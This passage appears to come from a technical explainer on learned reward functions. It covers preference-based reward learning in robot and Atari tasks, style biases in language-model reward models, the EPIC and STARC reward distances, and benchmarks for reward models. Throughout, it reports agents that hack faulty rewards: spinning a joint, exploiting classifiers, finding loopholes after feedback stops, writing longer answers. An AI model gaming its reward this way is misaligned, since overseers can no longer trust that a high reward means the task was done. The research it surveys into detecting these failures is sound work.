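Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised success in Feeding from 6% to 60%, but only from 4% to 10% in Reacher and from 0% to 1% in Itch Scratching. The method did better on HalfCheetah, a running robot whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. The network received that speed directly as an input, and with the largest dataset it correctly scored the expert above the agent trained on the learned reward.

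### The feeding robot

The Feeding network received the signed difference between the spoon's position and the mouth's. The true reward penalises the absolute distance, but the network learned to reward a lower signed difference. In almost every training run, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, where the two rules agree.

Suppose the spoon moves from 20 cm in front of the mouth to 10 cm, then reaches the mouth. A reward equal to minus the absolute distance goes from −20 to −10 to 0, and so does a reward equal to minus the signed distance. If the spoon continues to 10 cm behind the mouth, the absolute-distance reward falls to −10, but the signed-distance reward rises to +10. An agent trained on the signed-distance reward therefore moves the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

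More runs with the spoon in front of the face can't correct this error, and test pairs from such runs can't reveal it. A few labelled runs with the spoon behind the head could do both. The test was also fairly easy because most pairs compared runs with different amounts of random action. Such runs differ in many ways at once, so many wrong rules rank them correctly.

### Inputs the network doesn't need

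The true reward in Reacher depends on the distance to the target and the size of the motor torques. The network also received the joint angles, their speeds and the target's coordinates. In the training runs, higher speed coincided with slightly higher reward, so the network learned a small positive weight on speed.

A small weight can matter a lot if the agent can push the input far outside its usual range. If each unit of speed adds 0.05 to the reward and training runs never exceed a speed of 5, speed adds at most 0.25 in those runs. An agent that spins at a speed of 100 gets a reward of 5 from speed, which may be more than it could get by reaching the target.

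Removing all the irrelevant inputs drastically improved performance on Reacher, and performance fell almost in proportion to the number left in. Removing them didn't help in Feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the network needs. The designer could supply the absolute distance instead, which would rule out this particular mistake.

### Causes the network can't see

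Removing an input that matters can make the agent fail. In one Feeding experiment, the network received no information about the food. The resulting agent brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and it succeeded in only 4% of runs. With the food information restored, the success rate was 97%, compared with 60% in the main experiment.

An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so only the reward network needed this information. A designer may therefore want to give the reward network extra sensors during training, even if the finished robot won't have them.

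Itch Scratching shows that supplying the right measurements isn't always enough. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. The network received every measurement it needed to check these conditions but never learned to combine them. More comparisons, a larger network and fewer irrelevant inputs didn't solve the problem. Performance improved drastically once Tien and colleagues added an input that recorded whether a scratch had occurred. To add that input, however, the designer must already be able to write a program that detects scratches, which is a large part of writing the reward by hand.

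### Noisy labels and larger networks

The researchers also simulated imperfect raters. One chose with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, so most of its mistakes were on close calls. Another gave less weight to the earlier parts of a run, a third skipped pairs in which both runs were poor, and a fourth gave the wrong answer 10% of the time.

Noise in the ratings made the agents much worse, while the reward network's test accuracy stayed high. Accuracy with the Bradley-Terry rater and with the rater that skipped pairs was at least as high as with a perfect rater. The Bradley-Terry rater mislabelled less than 3% of pairs. The rater that skipped pairs made no mistakes, but the network trained on its labels never learned which of two poor runs was worse. One network with 99.5% validation accuracy produced a worse agent than one with 98.5% that had learned from less data.

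With noisy labels, collecting more comparisons seemed to make the agents worse, even though the share of wrong labels stayed the same. These networks used the plain Bradley-Terry loss. Allowing for random answers in the loss, as Christiano and colleagues did, might have reduced the damage.

Larger networks helped steadily only in Feeding with the largest dataset. In one comparison, Tien and colleagues measured how far a larger and a smaller network were from the true reward, using a distance explained in the next section, where 0 means equivalent. The larger network was slightly closer on the training runs (0.21 against 0.23) but further away on the behaviour that agents produced during reinforcement learning (0.71 against 0.60). A designer who chose the network with the better fit to the training runs would therefore have chosen the one that was further from the true reward during reinforcement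 learning.

### Which runs to show the raters

Because test accuracy on familiar runs is a poor guide, the choice of training runs matters a lot. The simplest source is an agent that acts at random, but it rarely succeeds at a difficult task, so its runs provide little evidence of what success looks like.

Adding noise to an expert's actions covers the route to the goal and many small departures from it, but random actions rarely produce a sustained mistake. An agent that earns reward for spinning will push a joint the same way every time. If each random action pushes the joint left or right with equal probability, 20 pushes to the left in a row happen about once in a million attempts.

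Another source is checkpoints, which are copies of an agent saved at different stages of its training. They can include the consistent mistakes of a half-trained agent, such as always stopping short of the target. In Reacher, noisy expert runs worked at least as well as checkpoints. Both methods need an agent that has already learned the task, and in these experiments it learned from the true reward. Outside a benchmark, the noisy expert would have to be a person or a policy trained to imitate one.

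None of these sources covers what an agent will do once it optimises a faulty reward. Changing the dynamics, as in the previous section, can add situations that the original environment never produces. The designer can also keep collecting comparisons from the agent as it trains, as Christiano and colleagues did. However, data concentrated on one agent's behaviour can cause problems for a new agent, as a later section describes.

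Tien and colleagues ran a preliminary test of this approach. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten runs from the latest agent, compared them with each other and with the earlier runs, and updated both the network and the agent. Test error stayed very low, but the agents still performed poorly. Each round added only a little training, so the result doesn't rule out that a different training schedule would work better.

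The researchers also tried to keep the agents' behaviour close to the behaviour in the training runs. They used a classifier to estimate how far it had moved and subtracted this estimate from the reward. The agents did even worse, because they found behaviour that exploited the errors of both the classifier and the reward network. The classifier was easier to exploit because it stayed fixed during training.

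### Finding out what the network depends on

A designer can also examine the network directly with a *saliency map*, which shows how much the output changes when each input changes slightly. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) used such maps in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* to examine networks trained to predict the true reward from an expert's runs.

In the first environment, an agent on a small grid had to reach a goal square in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The network received one image from before each move and one from after it. The true reward was 1 if the agent had just covered the goal and 0 otherwise. To compute this reward as intended, the network would have to find the goal in the first image and check whether the agent covered it in the second. But the saliency map showed that the output depended almost entirely on the second image.

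Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had learned a simpler rule, which is to output 0 if a goal is visible and 1 if none is. The rule works in training because the agent hides the goal when it stands on it. They tested the guess with altered scenes:

| Scene | Correct reward | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | About 1 |
| Two goals, agent on one of them | 1 | About 0 |
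| Many goals, agent on one of them | 1 | Clearly negative |

However, a wrong rule doesn't always produce a bad agent. In a new environment with two goals, agents trained on this reward did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. The network gave about 0 for standing on a goal and slightly less than 0 everywhere else, so reaching a goal was still the best choice. If the environment contained an object that made all the goals disappear, an agent trained on the same reward would go to that object.

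For Atari games, the researchers blurred one part of the screen at a time and recorded how much the network's output changed. The output depended mostly on the ball's position in Breakout and on the score display in Seaquest. The Seaquest display changes at the moment the agent earns a point, so the network only had to detect that some pixels had changed. In Breakout, the display changes one step later, so it was useless for detecting when the agent scored.

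Removing the score display from Seaquest made the learned reward much noisier, but an agent trained on it still scored 540, compared with 712 when the score was visible. Agents trained on the true reward also did worse without the display (934 against 1,746), so the drop doesn't come only from the reward network. Designers can use saliency maps to choose which altered scenes to try, but not to predict whether an agent will fail.

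### Better comparisons and stated reasons

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, tried to remove false clues by choosing comparisons more carefully. In some of their grid tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. Good runs go straight to the goal and stop there, so still water predicts success. A network that learns to reward still water will reward an agent for stopping anywhere.

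Their method, IMPEC, keeps a ranked list of runs and extends it as follows:

1. Choose the run whose place in the ranking would reduce uncertainty about the network's weights the most.
2. Ask a person to compare it with runs already on the list until its place is clear.
3. Infer how it compares with every other run on the list, and train on all these comparisons.

If a run ranks below the tenth in the list, for example, it must also be worse than the first nine, so nobody has to compare it with them.

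With the same number of questions, IMPEC raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7 in a task with lava, and from 3.5 to 7.2 in a version where the goal moved. It made little difference in two of the six tasks. The evidence is fairly weak, with five runs per task and a p-value below 0.05 in only one task. In a separate test with 25 runs per method, IMPEC failed twice and ordinary training failed six times. With ten times as many comparisons, ordinary training became about as reliable as IMPEC. Chen and colleagues kept the noise in the answers low and warn that the method may be sensitive to it. One wrong answer can put a run in the wrong place, and the method infers many wrong comparisons from that position.

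People can also say why they prefer a clip. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained networks on tasks where a robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. In each task, the larger cube always had the same colour, so a network could predict every preference from colour alone.

Their network represents a clip as a vector φ, and a language model turns the stated reason, "the cube is larger", into a vector ψ. The method then splits φ into a part that points along ψ and a remainder:

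φ = (φ · ψ / |ψ|²) ψ + remainder.

Training uses the first part to explain the preference. The stricter version of the method also pushes the rewards computed from the remainder to be equal for the two clips. If colour ends up in the remainder, it can't explain why one clip was better.

The test swapped the colours. With camera images, an ordinary network trained on the picking task was right only 17% of the time, far below chance, because it followed the colour. Training on four tasks together raised this to 53%, since the larger cube was red in two of them and blue in the others. Adding reasons raised it to 96%. In a version without images, accuracy was 54% for an ordinary single-task network, 78% with reasons for a quarter of the comparisons, and 82% with reasons for all of them. But a program supplied these reasons, and all of them were correct, whereas people may give vague reasons or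 not know why they prefer something.

### Length, style and spacing in language models

Reward models for language have the same problem, and the false clues are often features of style. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, more technical or more like a list, while trying to keep everything else the same. On average, these features had a correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's choices.

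The training data was part of the cause. When only one of two answers used a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. But people also preferred lists in the rewritten pairs, so the reward models mostly agreed with people about lists. The models did worst on vague and technical answers, where they disagreed with the human majority more than half the time.

Some clues to the labels exist in only one dataset. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) found that reward models can memorise which language model wrote an answer. If one model's answers usually win in the training data, that model's writing style predicts the labels even when the answer is bad.

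Other clues are so odd that people are unlikely to think of testing for them. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model propose features that might raise the reward, tested them on rewritten answers and repeatedly varied the most promising ones. They found that a leading open reward model often gave higher scores to answers with extra spaces between words. It also favoured answers with invented details about events that had never happened.

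Developers have tried to correct the best-known biases, sometimes too strongly. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) compared how reward models scored wrong answers to maths questions and correct answers of different lengths. An older model favoured long answers, but several newer ones penalised them, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. To correct this, the researchers estimated the direction in the network's internal vectors that separates long answers from short ones, then removed that component before the final layer computed the reward. The method reduced biases about length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer. It worked less well for flattery and for the styles of particular language models, which a single direction doesn't capture.

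Bharadwaj and colleagues instead trained the network on extra pairs in which the rejected answer had the unwanted feature. Disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The original networks hadn't favoured either feature more than people did, so the extra training overcorrected.

A test can hide this kind of overcorrection if it contains only cases where the clue misleads. In the hard pairs of RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, the better answer has the plainer style, and in the easy pairs it has the richer style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that a correction based only on length raised accuracy on the hard pairs from 42% to 72% but lowered it on the easy pairs from 88% to 46%. The correction had largely replaced a preference for richer style with a preference for plainer style.

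Even a correction that passes both tests may cause problems once an agent optimises the corrected reward. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty on length. Average answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty didn't have these effects. A short answer leaves less room for doubts and qualifications, and reward models already tend to favour confident answers.

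They also prove that no score on a fixed set of test answers can rule this out, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer. In their proof, the same corrected reward and test data lead to success with one starting model and harm with another, because the two models tend to produce different answers. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without creating or worsening another. They recommend optimising at least two different starting models against the corrected reward, then measuring correctness, length, confidence and flattery in the resulting answers.

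## Measuring the gap before training an agent

The most direct way to find out what a learned reward leads to is to train an agent on it, but this is slow and the result is hard to interpret. Poor performance may be due to the reinforcement learning algorithm, and an agent can perform well even if the reward is wrong in states it had no reason to visit. In an artificial experiment, the designer has the true reward function and can compare the learned one with it directly.

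### Why the raw difference misleads

Subtracting one reward from the other can show a large difference even when both have the same best policy. In the kitchen example, the true rewards for the dishwasher, counter and cupboard are 1, 0.5 and 0. Multiplying them by 100 changes them by up to 99, and potential shaping can change them by any amount, but neither affects which policy is best.

Small differences in reward can be just as misleading. An agent trained on rewards of 0.01, 0.005 and 0 goes to the dishwasher, while one trained on rewards of −0.01, −0.005 and 0 goes to the cupboard, even though the two sets differ by at most 0.02.

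### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance that ignores shaping and scale, called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. Tien and colleagues used it to compare their larger and smaller networks. It takes three steps:

1. Remove the shaping by replacing each reward function R with

   C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

   where the average is over states S and S′ and actions A drawn at random.
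2. Choose a *coverage distribution*, which is a collection of moves on which to compare the rewards, and compute the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over those moves.
3. Convert the correlation to a distance, D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The first step cancels the effect of the earlier potential on the kitchen, which adds 9 to the reward for entering and subtracts 10 for leaving when γ = 0.9. The potential lowers the average reward for moves out of the kitchen by 10. The first term in the brackets multiplies this change by 0.9, giving −9, which cancels the 9 added for entering. The second term uses the same average to add back the 10 subtracted for leaving.

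Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change its correlation with another reward, so the distance doesn't depend on scale. It is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite rewards.

In the three-place example, suppose the reward depends only on where the robot arrives and the coverage distribution includes each place equally often. The first step then just subtracts the average, 0.5, from each column:

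| Place | True reward, adjusted | Learned reward, adjusted | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: dishwasher | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B: counter | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| C: cupboard | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 0.25, and the squares in each column add up to 0.5, so the correlation is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. The distance is √(0.5/2), which is also 0.5. EPIC doesn't use the dynamics, so the distance is the same whether the dishwasher is open or locked. The designer can therefore find the error before anybody locks it.

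### The regret bound and its coverage constant

Gleave and colleagues prove that an agent that perfectly optimises the learned reward has a regret of at most

16 · K · ‖R‖ · D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward (its root mean square over the coverage distribution). K compares the coverage distribution with what the agents do. It has to be large enough that no move is more than K times as common at any step of an optimal agent's run as it is in the coverage distribution. This applies both to the agent that is optimal for the true reward and to the one that is optimal for the learned reward.

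The bound holds under any dynamics, but it is loose. If the robot makes a single move, we can set γ to 0. Each place makes up a third of the coverage distribution and an agent could go to the same one every time, so K is 3. The bound is then 16 × 3 × 0.65 × 0.5, or about 16, although the regret cannot exceed 1. To guarantee a regret below 0.5, the distance would have to be below about 0.016.

K matters most when the agent goes where the data is thin. Suppose a different reward network is exactly right about the dishwasher and the counter but gives the cupboard 2 instead of 0. An agent trained on it always goes to the cupboard and loses everything. The result of the comparison depends on how often the cupboard appears in the coverage distribution:

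| Share of moves that end at the cupboard | EPIC distance | K | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.91 | 3 | 28 |
| One in a thousand | 0.13 | 1,000 | About 1,600 |

With thin coverage, a designer who looks only at the distance would think the reward is fairly good, but the bound is too large to guarantee anything. K is usually unknown, because calculating it requires knowing what the optimal agents will do.

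Gleave and colleagues designed a similarly misleading reward, called Mirage, for a maze where the agent has to move around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage matches the true reward except at one spot far from the goal, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Its measured distance from the true reward was only 0.017 on moves by an agent acting at random and 0.00005 on moves by an expert, since neither often went near the spot. On a mixture of the two, the distance was 0.397, because the expert's actions often took the agent around the wall and the random ones then took it towards the spot.

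They also trained new agents on Mirage and on four learned rewards. The table uses the mixed coverage. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Reward used for training | EPIC distance | True return | True return with the wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to exact rewards | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, states only | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
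| Adversarial, states and actions | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distance separated the useful rewards from the useless ones, even in a maze where the old policies ran straight into the wall. It was less informative about how badly an agent would do, since the agent trained on Mirage did about as badly as an agent whose reward was more than twice as far from the true reward.

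### The case against EPIC

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object in *STARC* that EPIC's bound on regret depends on the size of individual rewards rather than the range of possible returns. The range matters because a loss of 1 is trivial if returns run from 0 to 1,000 but total if they run from 0 to 1. Individual rewards can be enormous even when the best and worst policies earn nearly the same return.

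For example, suppose a robot can push a dishwasher door high or low, and the door shuts half the time either way. Both reward functions give 100 when the door shuts and −100 when it stays open. The true reward adds 1 for pushing high, and the learned reward adds 1 for pushing low. The large rewards average zero whatever the robot does, so only the extra 1 affects its choice. The two rewards therefore lead to opposite behaviour. But if the four possible outcomes are equally common in the coverage distribution, the correlation between the rewards is 0.99995 and the EPIC distance is 0.005. The regret bound still holds, but it is 16, while the robot can lose at most 1.

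Skalse and colleagues define two properties that a good distance d should have. Suppose training moves an agent from any policy to another that the learned reward rates at least as highly.

- The distance is *sound* if the true return lost is never more than U · d · (best possible true return − worst possible true return), for some fixed number U. A small distance then guarantees a small loss.
- The distance is *complete* if, for some fixed positive number L, there is always a move of this kind that loses at least L · d · (best − worst). A large distance then means that a large loss is possible.

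They prove that EPIC has neither property. They also prove that every distance in a family they call STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) has both, and that any other distance with both must agree with STARC distances up to constant factors. Skalse and Abate's theorems about wrong assumptions use a distance from this family.

A STARC distance also takes three steps:

1. Replace each reward with

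   c(R)(s, a) = average over the next state S′ of [R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

   where V(s) is the average return from state s under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. The V terms remove shaping, and averaging over the next state removes redistribution.
2. Divide the result by its overall size, for example the square root of the sum of squares.
3. Measure how far apart the two results are.

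In the door example, the averages are 1 for pushing high and 0 for pushing low under the true reward, and the reverse under the learned one. Subtracting V, which is 0.5, gives (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). Step 2 scales these to (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), which are 2 apart, the greatest distance possible. Halving this distance gives 1, on the same scale as EPIC.

A policy's return is the sum of each move's reward multiplied by how often the policy makes that move, so only some directions in the space of reward functions affect the return. STARC works because it discards the other directions and, in effect, measures the angle between what remains of the two reward functions.

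### What STARC costs

Averaging over the next state requires knowing the environment's dynamics. With the dishwasher open, the halved STARC distance between the true and learned columns is 0.5, the same as the EPIC distance. With the dishwasher locked, only the counter and the cupboard remain, and the distance is 1 because the two rewards rank them in opposite orders. A designer who calculated the distance only for the open kitchen would underestimate the danger in the locked one.

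Skalse and colleagues don't regard this as much of a limitation, because a computer can estimate the averages by sampling from the environment, without a formula for its dynamics. Sampling is possible in a simulator, but it doesn't help with a robot that will work in houses nobody has seen yet, which is the case EPIC was designed for. The two rewards in the earlier example lead to the same behaviour on a slippery floor but different behaviour on a dry one. Their STARC distance on the slippery floor is 0, while their EPIC distance is positive. The positive distance is a drawback if the floor stays slippery, but it is useful information if the floor might dry.

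In experiments with 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.856 for the matching version of STARC, and 0.873 for another version of STARC. So STARC does better when the dynamics are known, but not by much. Distances are harder to estimate in larger environments. In a simulated robot arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between two rewards that differed only by shaping, whose true distance is 0, and 1.71 between exact opposites. The estimates ranked the tested rewards as expected, but the values themselves were not very informative.

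### When nobody has the true reward

Both distances require the true reward, so they cannot be used for most real tasks. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a benchmark's creators could train one reward network on a very large human dataset and use it as a stand-in. If the stand-in is within 0.1 of the true reward and a new network is within 0.2 of the stand-in, the new network is within 0.3 of the true reward, but someone still has to establish the 0.1 bound. Gleave and colleagues also suggest comparing networks trained by different methods, reasoning that a reward several methods arrive at is more likely to be right. But if the same behavior misleads every rater, all the methods will learn the same mistake.

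Developers mostly rely on held-out accuracy, the test accuracy discussed in the last section. It measures only whether the reward function scores each pair of options in the right order, and somebody else chose those options. Language model developers also use public benchmarks, which apply the same test to a standard set of questions.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts. About 70% are questions that people had asked chatbots and that no earlier benchmark had used. Most prompts come with one good answer and three bad ones, and the reward model has to score the good one highest. Random guessing would succeed on 25% of these prompts. A model that scores the good answer above any given bad one 80% of the time would succeed on only about 51% if its errors were independent. The prompts cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and following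 precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u.

A sixth category, Ties, has questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the correct ones. This is the only category in the benchmark that tests the size of score differences as well as their order.

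Reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The best model in Malik and colleagues' comparison averaged 84.1%, but scored only 66.3% on precise instructions.

### How well benchmark scores predict results

A benchmark is only useful to a developer if reward models that score well on it also produce good language models. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the trained policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results of training.

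In one of two tests of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues used best-of-n sampling, in which a language model wrote 16 answers to each question and the reward model picked one. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 score and average performance on seven other tests was 0.87.

In the second, they trained a language model with 17 different reward models using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Very low benchmark scores went with worse results, but reward models scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 produced about equally good language models. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the language model. These had started from a different base model than the language model, or had been trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own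 base model instead of downloading the reward model itself.

Best-of-n sampling is an easier test of a reward model than reinforcement learning because the language model doesn't change. The reward model only has to rank answers of a familiar kind, which is close to what the benchmark measures. During reinforcement learning, the answers change in response to the scores, and the reward model's particular weaknesses start to matter. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that higher RewardBench scores didn't always lead to better results in its training runs. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the language model raised its reward by writing longer answers, whereas answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

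### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

Even a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly can be a bad choice for reinforcement learning. In the earlier example, with rewards of 1 for the dishwasher and 0 for the cupboard, one update raised a new agent's chance of choosing the dishwasher from 50% to 73%. With rewards of 0.51 and 0.50, the order is still right, but the same update raises the chance only to 50.25%.

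Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a general version of this. They define *reward variance* as the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the current policy's own answers to a prompt. The time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

If the variance is 1,000 times lower, this minimum time is 10 times longer. Accuracy doesn't appear in the formula at all.

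In the kitchen example, multiplying both rewards by 100 would solve the problem. Multiplying helps less when the reward model's scores differ widely between answers the policy almost never gives but only slightly between its usual ones, because it widens all the gaps. Since variance depends on which answers the policy usually gives, the same reward model can train one language model quickly and another very slowly.

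To test this, Razin and colleagues used a *gold reward*, a large fixed reward model that stands in for the true reward. They trained five reward models on its preferences, varying the proportion of answers that came from the policy they were about to train. They made a sixth by compressing the gold reward's scores while keeping their order, so its accuracy was 100%. They put all six on a common scale and used each to train a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. The table gives the correlation between each property and the rise in gold reward after one pass through the training prompts.

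| Property of the reward model | Correlation with the rise in gold reward |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own answers | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on answers from other models | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 |

The negative correlations come from only six reward models, one of which was built to be perfectly accurate and uninformative, so they don't mean that accuracy is harmful. But the perfectly accurate model did raise the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes, training on one of the imperfect models worked better than training on the gold reward.

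This advantage is in speed. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and could start to fall. High variance also doesn't help if the reward model is inaccurate. Among four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest increase in its own score, but it was inaccurate and the gold reward didn't rise to match.

### Errors that do no harm

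Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally, although some have no effect on training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that policy gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, generally make an answer more likely only if it scores above the policy's current average. Suppose the average is 0.6, and a reward model scores a good answer 0.3 and a bad one 0.4. The ranking is wrong, but training won't move the policy towards the bad answer.

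Some reward errors even help training. In one simulation, the best answer had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8 and all the others had −1. The policy was initially much more likely to give the mediocre answer than the best one. Training on the true reward made it settle on the mediocre answer for a long time. When the researchers wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1 as well, the policy went straight to the best one.

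They used this to define a version of accuracy that ignores wrong rankings when all the worse answers score below the policy's average. They then trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The new measure usually predicted the rise in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was still below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

### Newer tests

Several benchmarks since RewardBench 2 test more specific abilities. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists one for long documents and another, *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), for individual users' preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* pairs an answer that meets a particular user's stated needs with one written to ignore them. No reward model got more than 75.94% right in any subject area. Ma and colleagues report that the benchmark's scores predict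 the results of best-of-n sampling and PPO better than earlier benchmarks of this kind. However, the main test doesn't show the reward model any information about the user, so a high score can't come from adapting to that person. Annotators also rated the rejected answers somewhat less helpful in general (4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the preferred answers), so a reward model could use general helpfulness to tell them apart.

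Another approach is to check the reasons for a verdict, which is possible with reward models that write an explanation before choosing an answer. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two such models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose scores on three benchmarks differed by less than one point. They used each to train the same language model, and the reward rose steadily in both cases. The language model kept improving on other tests when trained with Qwen3-14B, but its performance collapsed when trained with RRM-32B.

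The explanations showed a difference that the scores did not. On RewardBench 2, 36.7% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with a faulty reason, compared with 20.1% for Qwen3-14B. For example, a judge might correctly prefer a sympathetic answer, but only because it used bullet points. A language model trained with that judge can learn to write more bullet points without becoming more sympathetic. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the reference explanations and decided whether the judges' reasons matched them, so the exact percentages depend on its judgments.

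Judges that explain their reasoning don't always train better language models, though. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained judges of creative writing to imitate a gold model's choices between stories. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed test at every size. But when the researchers used the judges to train language models, the judges that answered immediately led to a higher peak rating from the gold model in seven of eight settings. Extra training also made one reasoning judge more accurate but less useful, since it trained a better language model at 79.2% accuracy than it did later at 82.3%.

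The gold model in this experiment came from the same family as the judges and answered immediately, which may have favoured the judges that also answered immediately. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two approaches, it chose the story from the immediate-judge approach in only 42. Stories that the gold model rated highly could also have obvious faults. In one setting, 94% of the stories written at the peak rating began with the same line.

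## Testing the reward on a new agent and under changed conditions

A designer can also test a learned reward by training with it again. *Relearning* has three steps:

1. Freeze the learned reward, so that no further feedback changes it.
2. Train a new agent on it from scratch, starting with a random policy.
3. Score the new agent on the true reward and compare it with the agent that trained alongside the network.

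Good behaviour by the first agent is weak evidence that the learned reward is correct, because the agent was trained on that reward and the reward was trained on clips of the agent. Suppose that early in training, the network gives a low reward for standing in the cellar, and the robot learns to stay away. Later clips never show the cellar, and as the network's weights change to fit those clips, its output for the cellar drifts upwards. This doesn't affect the first agent, which no longer goes there. But a new agent, which starts by wandering around the house, finds the cellar and stays because the reward there is now high.

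A designer who only wants the first agent, in the same environment, can keep that agent and discard the reward. McKinney and colleagues argue that a method used this way has learned a policy with the help of preferences and shouldn't count as reward learning. The reward has to work on its own if the designer later wants to use a stronger algorithm, a different kind of agent or a new environment.

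### Frozen rewards on Atari

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues ran an early version of this test on nine games. Their agents learned from human demonstrations and from up to 6,800 comparisons between short clips. In most experiments, a program made the comparisons from the game score, so human error had little effect. The researchers blacked out the displayed score so that the network couldn't read it. For each game, they froze the reward network from the best run and trained a new agent on it for 50 million steps.

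The new agents did not do significantly better than the original ones in any game, even though a finished reward network should be easier to learn from than one that is still changing. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse because they found loopholes in the reward, and the predicted reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed. In Montezuma's Revenge, a reward learned from comparisons generated by a program had matched the game score well on the original agent's play, but that check could not reveal loopholes the original agent didn't use.

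Agents sometimes found loopholes even while feedback continued, especially when the labels were noisy. But once the behaviour appeared in enough clips, the annotator could rate it lower, and training on those labels would correct the network. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when the feedback had stopped. Their result is reassuring for a designer who can keep collecting comparisons, but not for one who wants to reuse a finished reward.

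### A better first agent and a worse reward

To look for the causes of such failures, McKinney and colleagues used HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, whose true reward is forward speed minus a penalty for effort. A program generated 2,000 comparisons in 50 rounds, and the researchers varied only how long the first agent trained between rounds. It trained for 20,000 steps per round when the total was 1 million steps, and 160,000 when the total was 8 million. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each reward.

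More training improved the first agent's performance but reduced that of later agents. A designer who evaluated only the first agent would therefore choose the setting that produced the less useful reward.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that the cause is how well the clips cover different levels of skill. An agent that trains for longer between rounds runs well after fewer rounds, so most of the clips show good running. If it runs well after 5 of the 50 rounds, for example, only about 200 of the 2,000 comparisons come from before that point. If it needs 30 rounds, about 1,200 do. In the datasets they plotted, the clips from an 8-million-step run were concentrated at high true rewards, while those from a 1-million-step run covered the whole range. A network trained on the first set may distinguish good running from very good running but give poor guidance to a new agent, which can't yet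 run well.

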